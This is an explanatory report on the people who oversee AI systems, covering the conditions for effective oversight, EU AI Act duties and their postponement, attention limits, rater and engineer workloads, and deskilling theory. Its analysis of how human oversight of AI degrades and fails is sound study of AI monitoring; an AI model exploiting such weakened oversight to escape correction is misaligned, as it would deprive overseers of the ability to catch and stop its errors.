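# The human overseers of AI: who does the job and how it degrades

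## What overseeing an AI system involves and how the role can degrade

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system as it runs, or checking what it produces, and stepping in when something is wrong. A radiologist who reviews brain scans flagged by an AI tool does this work, as does a recruiter who can overrule an automated ranking of applicants. Governments rely on these overseers as a safeguard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that require human involvement in AI-driven decisions. The European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that governs AI systems across the bloc, imposes a more detailed duty.

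An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and to intervene when it goes wrong. The overseer's occupational position consists of a wage, some training, a caseload, a degree of authority and some prospect of promotion (or none). Oversight quality means the share of consequential errors that overseers catch and correct in time, weighed against false alarms and cost. How much the position affects oversight quality is an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing what the overseer is supposed to be able to do.

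### In the loop and on the loop

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organisation has to give named people the task, train them and fit them into its structure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also note that several people often share the work. In their hospital example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects its report on a particular patient, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy.

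A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens without their input, like a loan officer who must approve each recommendation before the money is lent. A person is *on the loop* when the system runs by itself and they can correct or stop it, like an operator who watches a fleet of driverless cars. A distracted loan officer approves everything and a distracted fleet operator does nothing, so in both cases the machine's output goes through. The loan officer is under pressure to work quickly, because they set the pace of the whole process and will face complaints if the queue grows. The fleet operator has to stay alert through hours in which no action is needed.

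### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive four conditions from what a person would need to achieve this, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives the overseer this power. Sterz and colleagues call a broken button a "pseudo-option", and they use the same label for a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. *Self-control* is the ability to decide what to do and carry it through. A person loses it through exhaustion, or through work so dull that any normal mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means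 the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system may have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to make the outcome worse.

On this account, effectiveness is a matter of degree. An overseer is effective when they meet the conditions well enough for the context, and the requirements for overseeing a factory robot differ from those for an admissions tool.

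Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder the four conditions, among them training, motivation, exhaustion, role conflicts and time pressure. The list does not include pay, staffing ratios (the number of systems or cases per overseer) or promotion. These act through the listed factors, and the table shows how they probably do so.

| Part of the job | What it changes for the overseer | Conditions it feeds |
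|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice on known system errors; a clear idea of what the job demands | All four |
| Staffing ratio | Time pressure and exhaustion | Epistemic access and self-control; causal power when the time to act is very short |
| Authority | Whether an override or a stop takes effect | Causal power |
| Pay | Motivation; who takes the job and how long they stay | Fitting intentions, self-control, epistemic access |
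| Career prospects | Motivation; conflict between careful checking and pleasing whoever decides on promotion | Mainly fitting intentions |

Sterz and colleagues argue for these links but did not measure their size. Some of the factors may either help or harm oversight. An overseer who must account for their decisions may pay closer attention, but one who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reaches a compatible view from work-design theory, the branch of psychology that studies what makes jobs motivating. It connects epistemic access with mastery of the work, and suggests that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely.

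### What EU law requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI in certain regulated products.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Most of these requirements concern epistemic access and causal power, and nothing in the article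 addresses fitting intentions.

The Act comes closest to a job description in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, which requires deployers to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a wage, a caseload, a minimum time per case or a rank in the organisation, and Article 26(3) expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The only headcount is in Article 14(5), which covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

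None of these oversight duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under EU safety law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market before the 2027 date is covered only if it is substantially modified afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that keeps an old hiring tool unchanged might therefore never have to ensure that its overseers have the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires.

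Article 4 imposes a weaker duty, which has applied since February 2025. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) recounts that the article first obliged providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who deal with AI. Since 27 July 2026 they need only take measures to "support the development" of that literacy. The final wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, adds that they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission had proposed dropping the duty for companies and that the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in softened form. AI literacy is general knowledge for everyone who works with AI, and it falls far short of training for a particular oversight post.

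Deployers have had to wait for official guidance on how much authority or support is "necessary". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave deployers' obligations to later guidelines. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists those later guidelines among the documents the Commission planned for 2026. In November of that year, McClune (2026) still complained in the opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that nobody says how to comply or who exactly the human in the loop is. Enforcement is also difficult, because an inspector can verify that a stop button exists much more easily than that the person beside it would press it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight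 Requirements in AI Regulation?* counts effective oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle.

### The hollowed-out role

A role is hollowed out when the overseer keeps the formal duty but no longer has the skill, time or power to perform it. The overseer is still on the rota and still ticks the approval box, but the checking no longer works.

In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, such an overseer has lost epistemic access, causal power or self-control. They treat exactly these three as the conditions for moral responsibility, which has an uncomfortable consequence. If an organisation strips an overseer of the means to prevent a harm, then on this account the overseer is not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, whatever the paperwork says. Gaube and colleagues describe the same situation as an illusion of human control, in which people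 hold the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. (The position of the person who then takes the blame has a name, the moral crumple zone.)

Automation bias, a person's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can look like a hollowed-out role from outside. But it can also affect a well-trained overseer with plenty of time and full authority, and someone in a hollowed-out role may rightly distrust the machine and be unable to do anything about it. Hollowing out does make automation bias more tempting, since a person with no time to look for other evidence has little to go on except the output.

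Abolishing the overseer's job also removes the duty to check the system. If a bank lets its software decide on loans with no human check, customers and regulators can at least see that no check exists. But if the bank keeps an overseer who no longer does any real checking, the job hides the lack of oversight, and other people may relax their own precautions because they believe somebody is checking.

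Capture by the overseen affects an overseer's intentions but not their abilities. An auditor who hopes for a job with the company under audit may have all the skills and power the work requires and choose not to use them. More training or time will not fix that, though it could fix a hollowed-out role.

An overseer's role can degrade even when the job is well paid and prestigious. Suppose a hospital pays a radiologist very well to confirm an AI tool's readings of head scans, but schedules so many that each gets only a few seconds. The radiologist has the expertise and authority to overrule the tool, but no time to examine the scan properly or to form a view before seeing the tool's answer, which is one of the remedies Sterz and colleagues discuss for the tendency to be swayed by a machine's suggestion.

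Suppose a factory inspector on a low wage watches an AI-controlled production line. The inspector can tell a bad part from a good one, has time to look, and can stop the line knowing that the supervisor will back the decision. This role is not hollowed out. The low wage may be unfair, and it may degrade the role over time if experienced inspectors leave or stop caring. But if the factory docks an inspector's pay for every stoppage, the inspector can still press the stop button but has almost no real authority to use it.

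The definition of hollowing out should not include bad pay and low rank, which are possible causes of it. Including them would make it true by definition that poor jobs produce poor oversight, a claim that needs evidence.

### Limits of attention

Some failures would occur however well the job was designed. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six of these double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

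Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of the targets they are looking for, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a laboratory stand-in for baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Searchers who almost always find nothing get used to answering "nothing there", and they answer quickly.

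Breaks, rotation between tasks and planted targets can soften both effects, but they don't remove the underlying tendency. People also tend to pay less attention to reliable systems. Sterz and colleagues draw on earlier automation research to argue that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system performs well, and that a long run without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness".

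When an AI system errs once in a hundred decisions, its errors are as rare as the rarest targets that Wolfe and colleagues tested. Their volunteers were looking for tools in a laboratory, so the 30% miss rate does not transfer directly to radiologists or loan officers, though the effect probably runs in the same direction. If the system improves to one error in a thousand, the overseer will tend to miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even with the same pay, training, hours and authority. A falling catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an employer has degraded the job.

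### The argument that better AI degrades oversight

The worry behind much writing on the subject is that oversight will decay *because* AI improves. Stated in full, it is a composite of claims from human-factors research, the sociology of work and economics:

1. Better AI makes errors rarer, so that checking looks unproductive.
2. Employers respond by cutting the overseers' pay, training, time or rank.
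3. Those cuts lower the chance that overseers catch the errors that remain.
4. The errors that remain still do serious harm.

A worked example shows how much each premise contributes. Take 10,000 decisions. At first the AI system gets 1% of them wrong and overseers catch 60% of the errors. Later the system gets 0.1% wrong, and overseers, now in a worse job, catch 20%. The number of errors that slip through is

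uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

| Situation | AI errors | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 60% catch rate | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Better system, 20% catch rate | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Better system, catch rate still 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better system, no overseers | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Arithmetic supports the claim that checking will look unproductive. If each check takes a minute, 10,000 checks take about 167 hours. With the earlier system, overseers found an error every three hours or so. With the better one, they would find one every 28 hours if they still caught 60% of errors. A manager who sees only one or two catches in a week will question whether the checking is worth paying for.

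The manager's response is less certain. Employers may make cuts, and Article 26(3) gives them considerable room to do so. They could also use software to pick out the doubtful cases and give a few well-paid experts more time on each. The four conditions make it plausible that cuts lower the catch rate, but the size of the effect matters, and some of the drop from 60% to 20% could come from the low-prevalence effect rather than from cuts.

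Suppose both claims hold anyway. In the example, the overseers' catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, and they catch 2 errors instead of 60. But uncaught errors also drop from 40 to 8, so the change is an improvement if we only count errors. Even with no overseers, only 10 errors would go uncaught. At these catch rates, uncaught errors would rise only if the AI's error rate had not at least halved, and here it fell tenfold.

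The argument therefore depends on the premise about serious harm. If the number of decisions stays the same, total harm in the example rises only if the average uncaught error does more than five times as much damage as before. That could happen if improvement removes the routine mistakes first and leaves the strange ones, but this needs to be shown for each use. Total harm can also rise if the organisation makes more decisions because AI is cheap and reliable. If it makes more than 50,000 decisions where it used to make 10,000, uncaught errors rise back above 40 with no change in their severity.

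A more modest version of the argument compares the degraded job with the one the employer could have kept. On that comparison, the cuts leave eight errors uncaught where there might have been four. If a minute per decision is enough to hold the catch rate at 60% (the low-prevalence effect may prevent this), catching the four extra errors takes at most 167 hours of checking, or about 42 hours per error. That much checking isn't worthwhile for a system that recommends films, but a hospital using a system to look for bleeding in the brain might well decide that finding one missed haemorrhage justifies 42 hours of a radiologist's time.

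## The people who oversee AI systems today

The people who oversee AI systems are professionals who check AI output in their own field, engineers who supervise software agents, outsourced raters and content moderators, remote staff for driverless vehicles, safety staff inside AI companies, and outside evaluators and regulators. Few of them have "AI overseer" as a job title. Some earn a software engineer's salary and can shut a system down, while others earn $15 an hour and never learn what happened to the errors they reported.

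### Professionals who check AI in their own field

Some professionals oversee AI as part of a job that predates it. A radiologist confirms an AI tool's reading, a translator corrects a machine draft, and a lawyer searches an AI-written brief for invented cases. They earn what their profession pays. They usually see one case at a time, together with the evidence behind it, such as the scan or the source text, so they can check the AI's answer against that evidence. They can reject the answer in that case, but management normally decides whether to keep the tool. Their years of training rarely covered the typical errors of the particular software they oversee.

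### Engineers who supervise agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Engineers who used to write code themselves now hand tasks to agents and check the results. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions covered about 235,000 people who used its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026, and put average use at 20 hours a week.

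Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also studied its own employees. In October 2026, four of its researchers published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). They drew on interviews with 17 employees, a staff survey, employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for particular jobs, messaging patterns, calendars and interviewers' score cards for job applicants. The company released charts and totals but no raw data, as Park (2026) notes in the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

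By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. The researchers added up the running time of sessions that employees had started, left out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and divided the total by headcount times 40 hours a week. The count excludes fleets of agents that run without an employee directing them, according to the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. A ratio of 6 to 1 means 240 agent hours per employee per week, or six sessions running at once throughout the working day (fewer if some run overnight).

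Some of those hours may have been idle. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person to respond (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Fortune), and the definition removes only the long waits. So the ratio is a poor measure of how much work the agents did, but better evidence of how many things were competing for each employee's attention.

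The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. Language models produce text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of a word, and the researchers assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ (250 × 60) = tokens ÷ 20,000.

In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, software engineer Hochstein (2026) reports that an employee would need 12 hours to read a week of agent output in marketing and communications; 26 in legal, policy and trust; 43 in finance and accounting; and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer would need more than ten people, each reading 40 hours a week, to get through that output, about 8.5 million tokens.

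Nobody needs to read all of it, because agents write a lot of scaffolding and repeated drafts, and a good automated test can replace reading for some purposes. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and deciding whether code is safe takes longer than reading it. An engineer at Anthropic still has to choose what to leave unread, and the agents' requests for help are a poor guide. Hochstein quotes an engineer comparing the agents to children who raise the same alarm about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger.

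Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work": writing instructions for agents, building dashboards, planning runs with several agents, and setting one agent to review another's output. In an automated classification of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. These figures don't measure the hours spent. Meta-work is also broader than oversight, since writing a better instruction for an agent doesn't involve checking its work.

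The researchers compared code that agents had written with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no significant difference in how often someone deleted or reverted the code within 90 days. This is only partly reassuring about quality, because people revert code when they notice a problem, so the revert rate would not show whether reviewers are missing more errors than they used to.

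Anthropic's hiring has also shifted away from junior staff, who made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that these figures are shares, and that total technical hiring kept growing while the company tripled in size. Even so, the number of junior hires would have held steady only if technical hiring had also tripled. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning said AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did about one in five in software. Interviewers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, which people need to supervise agents. This raises the question of whether anyone can acquire those skills without first working in a junior role.

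These findings may not carry over to other companies. Anthropic sells the tool, gets new models before anybody else, and employs people who have strong reasons to use them. One employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study of its engineers that they were in a privileged position. The hiring pattern does seem to extend further. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 client firms described few layoffs but reduced hiring. This is weak confirmation, because the firms are Claude customers and three researchers helped write both studies.

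One company's experience shows that agents may produce more than people can read within a year or so, even where the overseers are skilled, own shares in the business and have full authority to stop an agent. A firm with weaker staff that used agents as heavily would probably do no better. But we can't tell from one company how common this kind of work is, and most firms don't yet use agents nearly as heavily.

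### Outsourced raters and moderators

AI companies also pay large numbers of people to score what their models write. A rater typically sees a prompt and two answers, picks the better one, and marks it for accuracy and for breaches of the guidelines. Some raters also flag violent or sexual output for removal. Many of their colleagues instead label images or write example answers for a system to learn from. That work produces training data, and it counts as oversight only when the worker is checking what a system did.

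Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. GlobalLogic is a contractor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, and its workers rate output from Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries. Its rating team started in 2023 with 25 "super raters", who have specialist knowledge or advanced degrees, and grew to almost 2,000 people, most in the United States. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters.

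One rater's time per task fell from 30 minutes when she began to 15 minutes six months later. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words. If a task holds two such responses, reading them takes about four minutes at the speed Wilmers and colleagues assume, which leaves eleven minutes to verify every claim in both. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Her job title was "writing analyst", and nobody had warned her that she would be moderating extreme content.

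Raters received little training. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, got less than a week. Her managers first told her that quality mattered more than quantity, then pressed her about speed, and after two months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert on the subject. Raters could skip prompts outside their expertise until December 2024, when Google told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

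These raters had very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on a single score, and one worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing theirs. Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google presumably meant to reassure people about its products, but it came close to admitting that a rater who finds a dangerous answer cannot stop it. Alex, a rater quoted by Business Standard, compared the job to being a lifeguard, but unlike these raters, a lifeguard can intervene directly.

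Ten unhappy employees may not be representative of thousands. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, is a broader source, though hardly a neutral one. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the median wage to about $13.60 an hour. Of the respondents, 87% said their employers regularly gave them tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and 23% had health insurance through their employer. Unpaid time is also common among platform workers in the Global South, who went unpaid for about 34% of their working time in a 2022 study that AlgorithmWatch cites.

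Contracts vary even within one team. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, raters hired directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Alex, who had a full-time position, estimated that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project had contracts without benefits or paid leave.

Raters who objected to these terms took a risk. In February 2025, Fortune reported on a labour complaint that accused GlobalLogic of illegally restricting talk about pay. The company had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after Levario, who led a team of super raters, circulated a union survey on pay and benefits. GlobalLogic had been laying off raters in waves since the start of the year. In September it dismissed almost 250 people after several complained about pay discrepancies, according to an AFP report that the sociologist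 Antonio Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*. These events do not prove retaliation, but they give the remaining raters a reason to keep quiet about problems, including problems with the AI.

In 2026, more of the demand was for specialists. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a copywriter who lost her work to AI and signed up with Mercor. The company sells training data and has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. Katya had to install monitoring software, and her managers called the AI developer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and within days a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then offered her a job assessing chatbot conversations. She accepted, had an induction call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract, and worked until she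 had to sleep.

Advertised pay for this specialist work can be high. On 4 December 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a live count by the job board AITraining.jobs, recorded hourly rates from $24 at one platform to $300 at another for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. An advertised rate is a poor guide to annual income, however, because the work can end after two days.

Quick, insecure work also tempts raters to have a chatbot score a chatbot's answers. When they do, the AI company does not get the human check it pays for. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) reported that several contractors who reviewed prompts for ChatGPT had lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for AI use.

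Moderators on social media platforms oversee an older kind of AI. Automated filters remove or flag posts, and moderators rule on doubtful cases and appeals. Unlike most raters, they can therefore take down or restore individual posts. Many work for outsourcing firms, and the material they review can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims that the job had damaged the mental health of its US moderators. Their role is shrinking as the filters improve. In August 2025 TikTok told hundreds of moderators in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it shifted more of the work to AI.

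### Remote vehicle staff, safety teams and outsiders

When a driverless car's software cannot handle a situation, such as a lane blocked by roadworks, the car can send a request to a person in a control centre, who looks through its cameras. That person's powers depend on the company. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, remote staff respond to the car's requests while the software keeps driving. Baidu, which runs driverless taxis in China, has built remote cockpits from which staff can drive the car themselves. One person usually covers several cars.

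Safety staff at AI companies test models before release and study the logs of models already in use. They see more than any outsider. Their salaries are comparable to those of other AI researchers, and they often own shares in the company. They can recommend delaying a model's release, but the decision is normally made by senior managers, who are also responsible for revenue.

Outside evaluators are non-profit groups, specialist firms and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They mostly see what a developer agrees to show them, though a few now work inside the companies they assess. They can publish a warning but cannot block a release. Regulators have legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and fine them, but it cannot watch the models run day to day.

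### The workforces compared

| Workforce | Employer | What they see | What they can stop | Training | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Hospitals, banks, law firms; some work for themselves | One case and the evidence behind it | The AI's answer in that case | Years in the field; varies for the AI tool | The profession's usual pay |
| Engineers with agents | Any company that builds software | Part of the agents' output; how large a part is not known | A session, or a change to the code | Software engineering | Engineering salary; shares at Anthropic |
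| Raters and moderators | Mostly contractors and agencies | Single answers or posts, often without context | Moderators: a post. Raters: some flag content; the effect of one rating is not known | Less than a week in one Google case | US raters: $15 median in one survey, $16–32 at GlobalLogic |
| Remote vehicle staff | Driverless-car companies and contractors | Camera views from one car at a time | Varies: some advise the car, some can drive it | Set by each company | Varies by company and country |
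| AI company safety staff | AI developers | Unreleased models, test results, logs | They advise; management decides | Research or engineering | High, often with shares |
| Evaluators and regulators | Non-profits, firms, governments | What developers grant or the law compels | Evaluators: nothing directly. Regulators: what the law allows | Research, engineering or law | Varies; civil-service scales in government |

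Few of the people who oversee AI systems both see the errors up close and have the power to act on them. Raters read individual answers all day but can stop almost nothing, while regulators can impose fines but see very few answers. Engineers come closest to having both, but the systems produce more output than they can read.

### Oversight as a whole job and as an extra duty

Raters, moderators and remote vehicle staff oversee AI for their entire shift. Radiologists, loan officers and most engineers do it alongside other work, and the two arrangements fail in different ways.

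A full-time rater's only output is checking, so an employer can time the work, speed it up and replace anyone who falls behind. GlobalLogic halved the time it allowed one rater per task without changing her formal duties. The limits on attention also affect full-time overseers especially strongly, because they spend hours looking for rare errors with no other tasks to break up the work.

Engineers and radiologists who oversee AI have more standing and more varied work. But their employers judge them mainly on other work, such as features shipped or patients seen, and have no budget for oversight, so every minute of checking takes time from that work. As the number of agents grows, engineers skim a little more each month, and no timer or pay slip records the change.

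Article 26 of the AI Act sets the same requirements for someone who oversees a high-risk system forty hours a week and someone who does it for ten minutes between meetings. Its requirement that overseers have authority would change a great deal for a full-time checker who cannot stop anything. A loan officer who can already refuse the AI's recommendation would gain little from it, and would benefit more from a rule that reserved time for checking and lowered the daily loan quota to match. The article does not cover most raters and software engineers, because the systems they check do not count as high-risk.

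## Deskilling: how skilled work is divided into cheaper parts

GlobalLogic paid its generalist raters less than its specialist ones. Splitting work by skill and paying less for the easier part is an old practice, and the mathematician Charles Babbage explained its economics in 1832. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman built a theory of modern work on it, arguing that employers keep removing skill from jobs because this makes labour cheaper and easier to control. Sociologists call this process deskilling. Here the word refers to jobs that employers have redesigned, not to people who lose a skill through lack of practice.

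### Braverman's argument

Braverman starts with a tinsmith making funnels. To make one funnel, the tinsmith draws the outline, cuts the metal, rolls it and solders it. To make a hundred, he cuts all the pieces first and then rolls them all, because that is quicker. He has split up the process but still knows the whole of it. An employer can go further and permanently give the cutting to one person and the soldering to another, so that neither of them needs to know how to make a funnel.

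Babbage explained why dividing work saves money. A craftsman who can do every step must be paid the wage for the hardest one, even while doing the easiest. When the work is divided, the manufacturer pays only for the skill each step needs. On Babbage's figures for pin-making, employing only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled the cost of labour, even if they worked just as fast. Braverman also quotes an account of an American meatpacking line with more than thirty specialties and wages from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The 50-cent men did only the most delicate cutting, and the packers used lower-paid men wherever they could.

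But in complicated trades, the workers still knew more than their managers. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor set out to change that in the late nineteenth century. He ran metal-cutting experiments for 26 years, covering twelve variables such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. Machinists then had to follow instructions based on it. Braverman draws three principles from Taylor's writings: managers collect the workers' knowledge, move the thinking into a planning office, and use that knowledge to dictate each step. Braverman calls the second principle the separation of conception from execution. Taylor openly aimed to have machines run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who would cost less.

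Checking moved to the office along with planning. A machinist who planned a cut used to judge the result too, but under the new system managers inspected the work and workers on the shop floor carried on "more or less blindly", as Braverman puts it. The first people to check work as a separate task belonged to management, so his theory does not imply that checking is always low-grade work. But he expected employers to subdivide office work too. Taylor warned that planning staff must not stand around waiting for their kind of work to arrive, a rule that is hard to apply to an overseer whose job is to wait for rare errors.

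### The Babbage principle in numbers

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and an expert charges $60 an hour. If the expert does everything, it costs $6,000. But perhaps only 30 of those hours need the expert, and a worker on $20 an hour can handle the other 70. The cost is then

30 × $60 + 70 × $20 = $3,200,

a saving of 47%.

Splitting the job removes a check, because the expert who did the routine part was also checking it. An accountant who enters a client's bills may notice that one supplier has charged twice under two spellings of its name. A clerk who takes over the data entry will copy both bills correctly without recognising the duplicate, and the accountant no longer sees the bills.

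The employer can restore the check by paying the expert to review the routine work. Ten minutes of review for each routine hour adds about 11.7 hours, or $700. The table also shows what happens if an AI system does the routine part at an assumed cost of $1 for each hour of human work it replaces.

| Arrangement | Cost of the work | Cost of checking the routine part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert does everything | $6,000 | None separately | $6,000 |
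| Divided, nobody checks | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 |
| Divided, expert checks | $3,200 | $700 | $3,900 |
| AI does the routine part, expert checks | $1,870 | $700 | $2,570 |
| AI does the routine part, $20 worker checks | $1,870 | $233 | $2,103 |

Dividing the work and having an expert check it still costs 35% less than the undivided job. The employer could buy 40 minutes of expert checking for every hour of routine work before the saving disappeared, so the Babbage principle alone does not make checking unaffordable. But as AI makes the work itself cheaper, checking rises from 18% of the total cost to 27%, and a manager looking for savings will notice it.

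Applying the principle again would give the checking to the $20 worker and save $467 per job, but that worker may miss errors the expert would have caught. If the worker misses one more error in every ten jobs, the switch saves money only when such an error costs less than about $4,700.

Some kinds of checking still work well when they are split off from the rest of a skilled job. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor describes reorganising the inspection of steel balls for bicycle bearings. By his own account, 35 women came to do the work of 120, in shorter hours, for 80 to 100% more pay and with accuracy up by two thirds. Taylor had reason to exaggerate, but the result is believable because an inspector with sharp eyes can see a scratch on a ball without knowing how to make the ball. An invented court case in a legal brief, however, looks just like a real one, so a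 checker needs some legal training, or at least the time and means to look it up, to tell them apart.

### Braverman's critics

*Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner, 1983) reviewed the research and found that aggregate studies suggested little net change in the skill of jobs in the preceding years, although average skill should fall if employers everywhere are removing skill from jobs. Case studies showed skill rising in some places and falling in others. *The Deskilling Controversy* (Attewell, 1987) drew partly on original research to criticise Braverman's theory, evidence and methods.

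Braverman rejected the claim that jobs were being upgraded. He argued that growing industries promote some workers, which hides the long decline in skill, and that people gradually lower their standard for what counts as "skill". The second argument is too convenient, because it lets him dismiss any measurement that shows skill holding steady by saying the standard has fallen.

His pattern did occur in England, though, long before Taylor. *Human capital formation from occupations* classified the jobs of more than 30,000 English male workers between 1550 and 1850 and found that the unskilled share rose from 20% to nearly 40%. The share of highly skilled workmen also rose modestly, while the share in the middle shrank.

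Given these reviews, we can't judge from the economy-wide average whether a particular checking job is being deskilled. One hospital may be reducing the skill in its checkers' work while another trains them better. Job titles can also mislead. *The Upgrading and Downgrading of Occupations* (1988) argues that the apparent deskilling of clerks fits better with a shift in the boundary between neighbouring occupations. If a bank moves its hardest loan reviews to a new team of "AI risk specialists", the ordinary reviewers' work gets simpler, but the bank as a whole may still check loans as well as before.

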